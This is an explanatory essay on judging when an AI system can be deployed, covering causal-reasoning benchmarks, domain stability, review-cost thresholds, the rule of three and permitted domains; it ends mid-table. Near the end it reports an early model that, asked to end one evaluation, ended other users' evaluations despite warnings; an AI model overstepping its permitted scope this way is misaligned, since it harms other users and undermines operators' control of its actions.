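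Answers to counterfactual questions are even harder to grade. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.6%. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers, and half of the score depended on whether the answer's text supported each causal link, not on whether the link was true. The score is therefore better evidence of coherent explanation than of correct prediction.

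Earlier benchmarks mostly used written puzzles with known answers. The best known, CLadder, appeared in 2023, and recent models regularly score over 90% on it. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) showed in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that a simple classifier trained on superficial features of the questions scored 87%. Deleting the description of what causes what lowered the scores of five leading language models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They recommend keeping the program that generates the questions secret, or at least comparing language models with a simple model trained on the public questions.

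Comparing a system's score with that of random answers can be just as revealing. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on reconstructing causal graphs. The model scored 22.9%, slightly less than the 23.6% for random graphs, while a classical algorithm scored 42.7%. The researchers treat these results as a check on the benchmark, since a test on which random answers score so well needs recalibration.

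### A procedure for a particular deployment

None of these benchmarks can replace a test of the system's intended task. In their survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note that most benchmarks do not use material from practical settings, such as clinical records or legal cases. An assessor can build a more relevant test in four steps.

1. Write down the causal questions that the deployment poses. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between identifying causes described in a text, predicting what an action would do, and judging what would have happened otherwise. A system that summarises accident reports may need only the first ability, while one that adjusts a factory's machines needs the second.
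2. Build simulated cases with hidden mechanisms. The assessor should know the right answer, but the system should have no way to look it up. The cases should include the structures that could occur in the deployment, such as two simultaneous faults, and the system should have the same tools, memory and number of experiments as in real use. If the rules may change during use, some cases should change too. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, did this with a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it, switching the hidden rule partway through.
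3. Set the pass mark before running the test, separately for each causal structure. Someone who chose it afterwards could pick whichever of GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs suited them. An overall mark would also hide complete failure on one structure. The mark should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do, and the system should also have to beat a simple procedure.
4. Run enough cases to support the mark. A system that passes six out of six could still have a true success rate as low as 61%, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above 90% takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that it is above 99% takes 299.

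A pass would justify letting the tested version of the system handle that kind of question, with the same tools and under the conditions the cases represent. It would not show that the system understands causes in general, because the theorem by Richens and Everitt requires success under far more changes than a practical test can cover. It also would not show that the simulated cases resemble the real factory or ward. The assessor can check that only by comparing the cases with records of real faults and trying the system under supervision.

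A model that fails a test of causal reasoning might still be useful for some tasks. For example, a model that cannot diagnose a fault alone might be able to analyse experiments that an engineer has chosen, if it passes a separate test of that task. Failing the test also would not show that people do better, since they make causal errors too.

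## Judging whether a domain is stable

Test results show how a system performs under test conditions, and anyone deciding whether to deploy it also needs to know how long those conditions will last. In a stable domain, people can expect the relations the system relies on to hold while it is in use.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer sets out his stable-world principle in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, which the magazine Behavioral Scientist excerpted from a 2022 book. He holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable conditions with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty.

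The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 limited his theory of rational choice to "small worlds". In a small world, the decision-maker knows every possible future state and what each action would lead to in each one. A lottery is a small world because the tickets and prizes are fixed, but planning a picnic is not, since nobody can list everything that might happen. Later writers called situations like the picnic "large worlds".

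Savage also excluded chess, for a different reason. The rules are known, but there are far too many possible games to compare. Yet *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, counts chess and Go among the big successes of AI. For an assessor, then, the number of possibilities matters less than whether the rules stay the same.

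A large world can easily look like a small one. For example, a lender knows that each borrower will either repay or default, but cannot list all the events that could change how many default.

### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, which used web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures about a week late. Google's engineers compared about 50 million search terms with past CDC figures and kept 45. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007 and tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, where its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

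The model was trained on years when flu peaked in winter and faded in summer, and it missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009. The engineers increased the number of search variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google made two more updates and closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared all of Google Flu Trends' published estimates with a recency rule, which predicts that flu will account for the same share of visits this week as last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the average error was 0.38 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.20 for the rule. Flu accounted for about 1.8% of visits on average, so a forecast of zero every week would have had an average error of about 1.8 points.

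The comparison slightly favors the rule because it used the CDC's final figures, which were not available at the time. With the figures as first published, the errors were 0.42 and 0.27. The rule also works only if the CDC keeps counting, and it produces its forecast on the Friday of the week being forecast, whereas Google could update its estimates daily.

The virus was only one source of instability. Many people searched for flu terms because they were curious about the news. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches and by offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) treats those changes as a more likely cause of the long overestimate than media panic, because the same version of the model had worked during earlier flu scares.

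### Whether simple rules and people cope better

In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the econometrician Jennifer Castle (2021) accepts that the recency rule beat Google's model but disputes the reason. She argues that a model's success depends on how quickly it adapts, regardless of its complexity. A forecast fixed at the long-run average, for example, is very simple but fails badly when the average shifts.

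Suppose flu visits vary randomly and independently from week to week around an average of 2%, with a typical deviation of σ = 0.3 points, and the average then jumps by d = 3 points to 5%. A model fixed at the old average has a typical error (root mean square) of √(σ² + d²), or about 3 points, every week until someone updates it. The recency rule makes one large error in the week of the jump. After that, its typical error is √(2σ²), or about 0.4 points, because last week's random variation adds to this week's. Without a jump, the fixed model would have a smaller typical error than the rule, at 0.3 points. After a jump, the rule has the smaller typical error whenever d is larger than σ.

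As further evidence for adaptability, Castle notes that a highly complex model won the M4 contest, a large forecasting competition, and that the recency rule always lags behind an exponentially growing epidemic. Lazer and colleagues found that search data were useful when combined with official figures. In their test period, the average error was 0.49 points for Google Flu Trends, 0.31 for a model based on older CDC figures and 0.23 for a model that used both and corrected for Google's recent errors. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that simple and complex models each do better in some situations.

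More recent tests support this. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained neural networks on data up to a certain year and tested them on later years. In one task, the networks had to tell male from female students in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate networks lost about twice as many percentage points of accuracy in later years as the simplest one, but on average they were still about 17 points ahead of it. Their lead disappeared only for the most distant years. On Amazon reviews, the models that fitted the training years most closely were among the least accurate when the gap between training and test years was long enough. A complex model can therefore be the better choice if its owners retrain it often, but it can fall behind a simpler one after years without retraining.

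Gigerenzer's claim about people is harder to support. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not, however confident they feel. Even a skilled firefighter may misjudge a burning skyscraper with unusual structural damage.

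Algorithms do well under much the same conditions, so outside the stable domain the expert can become unreliable along with the system. Where cues are weak, formulas tend to do better than people because they apply the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63 of them and less accurate in eight. The studies were not designed to test changing conditions, and Kahneman and Klein would use an algorithm only where change is unlikely to make it obsolete. The results are still a reason to compare any human fallback with a simple rule before relying on it.

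### Instability that the system causes

Kahneman and Klein also describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. The feedback he got was quick and clear but worthless as a test of his judgment.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines a performative prediction as one that can change the reality it is about, either by making itself wrong or by coming true as a result. For example, once a lender scores applicants automatically, applicants may adjust their finances to suit the score, which then no longer measures what it did before.

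*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example of a self-defeating forecast. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single number can be right, because a forecast of 90% leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 10% leads to one. The forecaster can avoid this problem by making two forecasts, that there will be an outbreak without distancing and that there will be none with it. Both stay correct whatever the government does, but making them requires knowing the effect of distancing.

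Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that a medical model can harm patients without losing its ability to rank them by risk. In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats two equal-sized groups of cancer patients, and 40% of group A and 60% of group B survive for a year. A model learns these rates, and doctors stop giving group A a harsh treatment that seems to do them little good. But the treatment was helping, and survival in group A falls to 20%, so the model is still correct in ranking group A as higher risk.

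The model now looks better because its AUC, the measure of ranking used for the pneumonia models, rises from 0.60 to 0.71 as the two groups' survival rates move further apart. Someone who compared predicted with actual survival would see that the model predicted 40% for group A but only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict 20% for group A, and that prediction will be correct for as long as the doctors act on it.

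Researchers call such a resting point performatively stable, meaning that the predictions match the outcomes that follow from acting on them. This differs from the stability an assessor is looking for. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, in the sense of matching outcomes across many cases, even when the predictions influence them, but he adds that such predictions are often undesirable. Accuracy after deployment is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe to act on, and the hospital would need to compare similar patients who did and did not get the treatment.

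### Zillow's house-buying programme

Long records and quick feedback can make a domain look more stable than it is. The US property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018, using algorithms to help set its offers and planning to resell within months. It had years of sale records and learned each house's resale price soon after buying it. In November 2021, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter, the company announced that it would close the programme and cut about 25% of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

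A buyer in this position faces two kinds of instability. Prices can change direction between purchase and resale, and the company's offers affect which houses it ends up owning. Suppose a model overvalues half of all houses by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount. Its average error on past sales is zero. But if owners know what their houses are worth, only those offered $20,000 too much will accept, so the company will overpay for every house it buys.

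It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss came from either effect. The company also chose how many houses to buy and how fast, and its rival Opendoor kept buying through the same period.

### A procedure for judging stability

An assessor can look for all these kinds of instability before deployment, in four steps.

1. Train the system on earlier years and test it on later ones. The gap should be at least as long as the system will run between updates, and the test should use only data that were available at the time. Repeating the test from several starting years shows how much the result depends on one lucky period. The assessor should measure the size of the errors as well as the correlation, since forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The recency rule, or another simple method, should be part of the comparison.
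2. Train it at some sites and test it at others, as Nastl and Hardt did with their 16 tasks. The new sites should differ in the ways that users will. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, recall an early handwriting contest in which systems trained on the writing of census workers made under 1% errors on more of the same, but did much worse on the writing of high-school students.
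3. List what could change the relations that the system relies on, including its own effects. The people who produce the data are often the best source. A Google search engineer could have warned that a redesign was coming, which no record of past searches would show.
4. Check how soon outcomes become known, and for whom. If a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and defaults take a year to appear, it will have made 12,000 more loans before it sees the first results of a change. It never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

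A fall in accuracy in the first step can have two causes. The model may be out of date, or the later cases may be harder for any model, a possibility that *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) warns is easy to overlook. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) separates the two in a study of models that predict suicide attempts, by comparing an old model with one trained on current data:

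loss from ageing = (AUC of current model − AUC of old model) / AUC of current model

with both models tested on the same year. If the old model scores 0.76 and the current one 0.80, ageing has cost 5%, and retraining would recover it. If both score 0.76, retraining will not help.

When accuracy varies from year to year, the latest result usually predicts the next one better than the average does. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open language models on 12 sets of dated questions and tasks. Predicting the next year's score from the latest year's gave an average error about a third smaller than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. For monthly scores the error was about a fifth smaller, and forecasting methods that modelled the trend did better still. Accuracy does not always decline on more recent material. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on it when predicting scientific citations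 but better when answering questions about the news.

### How much accuracy real shifts cost

The loss in performance when conditions change varies greatly between tasks. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an example of a change in location, testing a diabetes model on a second dataset.

| Task | What changed | Original conditions | New conditions | Source |
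|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling male from female portraits, best networks | Later years | 92.8% accuracy | 79.0% | Holzinger and Colletti |
| The same task, simplest network | Later years | 69.3% accuracy | About 62% | Holzinger and Colletti |
| Sorting scientific papers by subject, most models | Later years | AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 | About 0.03 lower | Holzinger and Colletti |
| Predicting diabetes | Another dataset | AUC of 0.794 | 0.717 | *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* |

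The diabetes model's AUC fell by 9.7%, close to the median falls of 10% to 12% that the paper cites from reviews of clinical models at new sites. The practical effect was larger, with the share of flagged people who had diabetes falling from 43.8% in the original data to 22.3% in the new data, partly because diabetes was less common there. The new data also relied on self-reports instead of laboratory tests, so some of the fall may reflect a change in what counted as diabetes.

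Some systems perform as well in later periods as in their original test. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care had an AUC of 0.870 in the original test and 0.894 and 0.892 in two later periods.

Even for one kind of task, the loss depends on the details. Holzinger and Colletti note that Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark, found a loss of roughly 20% on a related task of sorting papers, but their own version had only seven subject categories and used a different measure. These figures suggest that a loss of 10% is ordinary, but an assessor still has to measure the loss for the system being assessed. Because a visible change in the data may do no damage, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) classes each shift as benign or harmful by how far accuracy drops. It covers 14 datasets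 split by criteria such as hospital, US state and the 2008 financial crisis.

### What a clean back-test leaves open

Google Flu Trends passed its test on later data because the test year contained no epidemic out of season. Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out that data from a new period or place is a much harder test than held-back records from the same one, because unforeseen events can occur. Even so, a back-test can include only the events that did occur. According to Castle's analysis, a close fit to the past offers no protection against a large jump in the average, because the size of the jump then determines nearly all of the error.

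Even a long record without a serious break gives limited assurance that a domain is stable. If a break is equally likely every year, independently of other years, the arithmetic used earlier for test cases applies. Ten clean years cannot rule out a yearly chance as high as 26%, and showing that the chance is below 1% would take 299 clean years. Testing at 30 hospitals for ten years does not provide 300 independent years, because a new virus or a national change in record-keeping can affect every hospital at once, as Covid-19 did.

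The records contain no breaks caused by the system itself, because it was not yet in use. The best evidence about such breaks comes from a limited trial in which staff act on the system's output at some sites and not at others. A trial can show that patients are doing worse or that applicants have started to game a score, but it misses effects that appear after it ends.

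## Judging whether errors are affordable

A back-test cannot rule out a future break, so the owner of a system also has to judge whether it could tolerate the resulting errors. That depends on the harm or loss from a wrong output, including what it takes to undo it. Unless the harm or loss is as small as it is for film recommendations, the owner has to decide which outputs a person should review.

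### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule is that a system should abstain, meaning decline to answer and pass the case on, whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), on pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) states it in this general form.

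Chow treated the cost of abstaining as fixed, but a person who reviews the case may also miss the error. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, C the cost of an error, c the cost of a review and r the share of errors that the reviewer catches. The expected costs are then

without review: pC

with review: c + (1 − r)pC

Review is cheaper when the loss it prevents, rpC, is greater than c. That happens when

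p > c / (rC)

Suppose an insurer uses a system to decide home-insurance claims. A wrong decision costs $2,000, a review costs $20, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Review saves money on average when the error rate is above 20 / (0.6 × 2,000), or 1.67%. If reviewers caught every error, this threshold would be 1%. The 60% is invented, and a real insurer would have to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

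The formula assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. If they wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, and each mistake costs the same $2,000, the threshold rises to 3.3%. Inaccurate reviewers can even increase the total number of errors. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The model alone was right on 92.7% of days. When simulated reviewers with 90% accuracy took over the doubtful days, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%, but with 95% accurate reviewers it rose to 93.6%. Reviewers reduce errors only if they are more accurate than the model on the cases they receive, which here meant about 93% accuracy.

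How bad an error is can also depend on which way the system is wrong. In the river example, Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm only three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction that the river is safe should go to review if its chance of error is above 1%, but a prediction that it is too warm should go only if that chance is above 33%.

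Review costs also vary. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to other work as part of the cost, which raises the threshold for review when reviewers are busy. If they can handle only 50 cases a day, they should get the 50 with the largest expected saving, rpC − c. In some work, checking an output takes nearly as long as deciding the case from scratch. *The Checking Problem* (2026) concludes that a system is not worth using for such work, however rarely it is wrong.

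The owner can sometimes lower C without improving the system. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) splits the expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. If holding each payment for a day let the insurer reverse 90% of its mistakes at no cost, C would fall from $2,000 to $200 and the threshold would rise to 16.7%.

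Some errors have no obvious price. Instead of setting one, Franc and colleagues suggest fixing either the highest acceptable error rate among unreviewed cases or the share of cases that people can review. They prove that the best policy has the same form in all three approaches, which is to rank the cases by expected loss and send those above a cut-off to a person. The cut-off still implies a price for errors. At the review cost and catch rate above, a hospital that reviews only cases with more than a 2% chance of error is acting as if an error costs about $1,667.

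### How an average misleads

The threshold applies to each case, but owners often know only the average error rate. Suppose that 95% of the insurer's claims are familiar and the system gets 0.5% of them wrong. The other 5% come from a new situation, such as a kind of flood that was absent from the training data, and the system gets 20% of those wrong. The average error rate is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%

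This is below the 1.67% threshold, so an insurer that looked only at the average would review no claims. The table shows the cost of that decision per 1,000 claims.

| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $29,500 | $29,500 |
| Review everything | $20,000 | $11,800 | $31,800 |
| Review only the 50 new claims | $1,000 | $17,500 | $18,500 |

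Reviewing the 50 new claims costs $1,000 and saves $12,000. Reviewing the familiar ones as well would cost another $19,000 and save only $5,700. An insurer that looked only at the average would correctly decide against reviewing every claim, but could miss the better option of reviewing just the new ones. A way of recognising the new claims would be worth up to $11,000 per 1,000 claims to this insurer.

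The system's own estimate of p may not help, because it can be wrong in the cases that matter. Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River model at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule, using the model's confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of those days for review. With perfect reviewers, reviewing every day would have been the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. At the original station, Chow's rule had been the cheapest policy they tested.

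Reviewers who know only the average can make the same mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes 540 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts written by AI. The prompt gave the error rate, and at the stated costs a full check was worthwhile above 4.5%. In almost every session the model checked either all of the lines or none, and it switched from none to all near that rate. Reviewers who behaved this way and knew only the insurer's 1.475% average would skip the flood claims along with the rest.

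### Harm that money does not measure well

Expected cost is an average over many cases, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a chemical company's control system makes a million decisions a year, and each has a one in ten million chance of causing an explosion that kills people and costs the company $20 million. The expected financial loss is $2 per decision, so a $20 review of each decision would cost more than it saved. Yet the company has almost a 10% chance each year of causing deaths that it cannot undo.

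In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, Srivastava (2026) therefore assesses the expected loss separately from the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, so that a good result on the first cannot make up for a bad result on the second. Srivastava also proposes that the owner classify an AI agent's actions by how easily someone can reverse them, and require human approval for actions at or above a chosen class. The method is untested, but separating the two losses is useful because the best protection against a rare disaster may not be human review. The chemical company, for example, could fit a pressure valve that works whatever the AI system does.

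The second problem is that whoever sets the threshold may not be the one who pays for the errors. If the insurer bears only $150 of each $2,000 loss and its customers bear the rest, its threshold is 22%, and it saves money by reviewing nothing, not even the flood claims. Using the full $2,000 corrects the calculation but does not make the result fair. Even with review, 8% of customers with flood claims get a wrong decision, 16 times the rate for everyone else, and they did not choose to have a computer decide their claims.

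Limiting the error rate for each group guards against serious failures more directly than penalizing errors more heavily. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a system can score higher than another on any weighted average while failing completely on a critical measure. For example, on ten equally weighted measures, a system that is perfect on nine and always wrong on the tenth scores 90%. It still ranks above a system that scores 80% on all ten, even if the tenth measures whether money goes to the right account.

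### Errors that repeat across customers

Suppose a company serves 1,000 customers and each has a 1% chance of suffering an error. If the errors are independent, the company can expect about ten and will almost never see more than 20. If they all have the same cause, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected cost is the same, but a company that could easily compensate ten customers might not survive compensating 1,000.

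Identical systems can repeat the same error wherever they are used. A doctor who wrongly believes that asthma protects against pneumonia endangers their own patients, but the rejected pneumonia network could have made that mistake at every hospital that used it. Before expanding a system's use, its owner should therefore estimate the harm an error would do if it happened everywhere at once and continued until someone noticed and stopped it.

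A second AI system used as a checker helps less than its accuracy suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

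A backup safeguard adds less protection when it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. If one safeguard fails in 10% of cases and a backup fails in 20%, both fail in 2% of cases if their failures are independent. If the backup always fails when the first one does, both fail in 10%, and the backup adds nothing. The catch rate r in the review formula must therefore come from tests on errors the system makes, since a checker that catches other errors well may miss these. Forecasting errors seem to be less correlated among people than among language models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old, and the paper did not measure how often people share the errors of a model they are checking.

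### The cost of not deploying

An error rate that looks too high may still be lower than the one people would have without the system. Srivastava defines the incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss without it, which can be negative. Suppose people working without the system would get 3% of the insurer's claims wrong, whether the claims were familiar or new. They would make 30 errors per 1,000 claims, compared with 14.75 for the system running without review. An insurer that rejected the system because of its errors on flood claims would have about twice as many errors overall.

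It could make fewer errors by using the system only for the familiar claims and giving the new ones to people. That would lead to 6.25 errors, 4.75 on the familiar claims and 1.5 on the new ones. This numerical case for domain restriction depends on people doing better than the system on the new claims. If people also got 20% of flood claims wrong, the restriction would prevent no errors. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition make that a real possibility.

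The comparison should therefore use human results on the same kinds of case, and include delays and people who get no service. A rural clinic without a specialist should compare a diagnostic system with the care its patients would otherwise receive, if any.

### The rule of three

The review threshold is useful only if the owner can show that the real error rate is below it. For a clean test record, the arithmetic used earlier for test cases and clean years has a simple approximation. The highest error rate p that n independent clean cases leave open, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the result is

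p ≈ 3 / n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of operations. Under this rule, a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 3%.

Showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean cases. A single error along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000. Combining the rule with the review threshold gives the number of clean cases that would justify leaving a system unreviewed:

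n ≈ 3rC / c

For the insurer, this is 180 claims. If an error cost $2 million instead of $2,000, it would be 180,000 claims. The more an error costs, the longer the owner has to keep reviewing before the record can justify stopping.

These figures hold only for the conditions sampled. If 5% of 30,000 clean test cases came from the new situation, that group has 1,500 cases and its bound is 1 in 500, not 1 in 10,000. If none did, the test provides no bound for that group. Related cases, such as hospitals in a back-test, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives another example, invoices that share one supplier's template.

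Safety tests of language models face the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful output. If a model produces none, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about 5,700 harmful outputs per million prompts of that kind. Kaur concludes that such tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence.

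The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds in cost calculations to be cautious can backfire. For instance, a hospital that assigned reviewers according to these bounds would send them to the tools with the shortest records, which may not be the tools that make the most errors.

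### Legal risk categories

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, much like the cost formula, but its categories depend mainly on what a system is for. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires some systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI. It puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used in eight listed areas, among them hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It puts few duties on most other systems.

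The duties for the eight areas cover risk management, data quality and human oversight. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a regulation adopted in 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left their content unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo objects that the delay only gave more time and that the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive.

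The two approaches differ on hiring. *AI is Not a High-Precision Technology*, an article by Tshilidzi Marwala (2024) for the United Nations University, contrasts hiring, where a mistake might lead to a bad hire, with nuclear technology, where it could lead to a disaster. An employer may well be able to tolerate a bad hire. The Act still treats hiring systems as high-risk, which makes sense if we also count the harm to applicants who are wrongly rejected and may face the same error at the next employer.

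A category is also easier to apply than a formula, because nobody needs to estimate p or C, and a company cannot avoid it by assuming a low error cost. But it does not account for differences in accuracy or error cost between systems. An accurate hiring system and an inaccurate one fall into the same category, although the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The insurer's system for home claims is outside the eight areas, even if its errors cost customers more than those of many systems inside them. The Act also requires human oversight, but that requirement does not determine which cases a person should review.

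An owner can first rule out options that breach legal duties or other hard limits, then use the cost formula to choose among the rest. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets out this order for financial documents. It requires the upper bound on each critical error to be below a limit fixed in advance, and then selects the lowest-cost review threshold that the available staff can handle. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system does not qualify to run without review, and the owner may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

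## Writing and enforcing the permitted domain

Once the owner decides which cases a system can handle at an affordable cost, someone has to write down the limits precisely enough for staff and software to apply them. Vehicle makers define these limits in an operational design domain, medical device makers put them in a statement of intended use, and companies that use language-model agents write a list of tasks and permissions.

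### Vehicles

An operational design domain is usually defined as the set of conditions that engineers designed a driving feature to handle, such as place, weather, time of day, and kind of road and traffic. The definition comes from SAE J3016, an engineering standard on driving automation. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, uses it in a proposal for a machine-readable format. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

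The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2023), sorts the conditions into three groups in its standard 34503:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, lanes, signs, junctions, road surface, temporary structures |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, connectivity |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the vehicle itself |

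The developer can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with others. For instance, they might include motorways, exclude snow, and allow night driving only below 60 km/h. ASAM wants every limit to be clearly either met or not met, so "light rain" would have to be replaced with a figure such as 2.5 mm an hour.

The developer also needs a default for conditions that the document does not mention. A permissive default allows the vehicle to drive in them, and a restrictive default forbids it. The restrictive default is safer when something new appears on the roads, such as an unfamiliar type of electric scooter, but only if the vehicle can detect that the scooter is new.

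ISO distinguishes the operational design domain from the target operational domain, which is the conditions at the place of use. For example, a taxi service in Oslo will meet snow even if its vehicles cannot drive in it. ISO accepts that no written domain will cover everything at the place of use, so the vehicle needs a fallback, such as pulling over, when it leaves its domain. The standard does not cover how the vehicle should monitor conditions. Guidance from the University of York asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within its domain, detects when it has left, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within its domain may need to narrow the domain.

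### Medical devices

A medical device's intended use describes what the device is for more than the setting it is used in. The EU's Medical Device Regulation calls this the intended purpose and defines it by what the manufacturer states in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. In the US, manufacturers also state which condition the device detects or treats and in which patients.

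In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The authorisation covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only photographs from one model of camera. The FDA advised against using the system during pregnancy, when the disease can progress very quickly, because its makers did not intend it to assess rapid progression. Pregnancy is a good condition to write into a boundary because staff can usually check for it and there is a known reason the system might fail.

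A statement of intended use should name the decision the model will inform as well as the patients it covers. "Estimates the risk of death in adults with pneumonia" would allow the model to be used both to compare hospitals and to decide which patients to send home, even if the model had passed an audit only for comparing hospitals.

### Language-model agents

An agent is a language model that acts through software, for instance by editing files or making payments. Its task list sets out what it should do, and its permissions determine which files, tools and networks it can reach.

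A mistake can do more damage when an AI system has broader permissions than its task requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Mythos Preview describes a researcher who asked an early version to end one evaluation on a server. The model ended all similar evaluations, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Permission to stop only the requested evaluation would have prevented it from ending the others.

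### A boundary written out

The insurer from the cost calculations could write the following boundary for an agent that decides home-insurance claims. All the details are invented.

| Item | Permitted domain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide how much to pay on a claim, but not whether a customer has committed fraud or what premium to charge |
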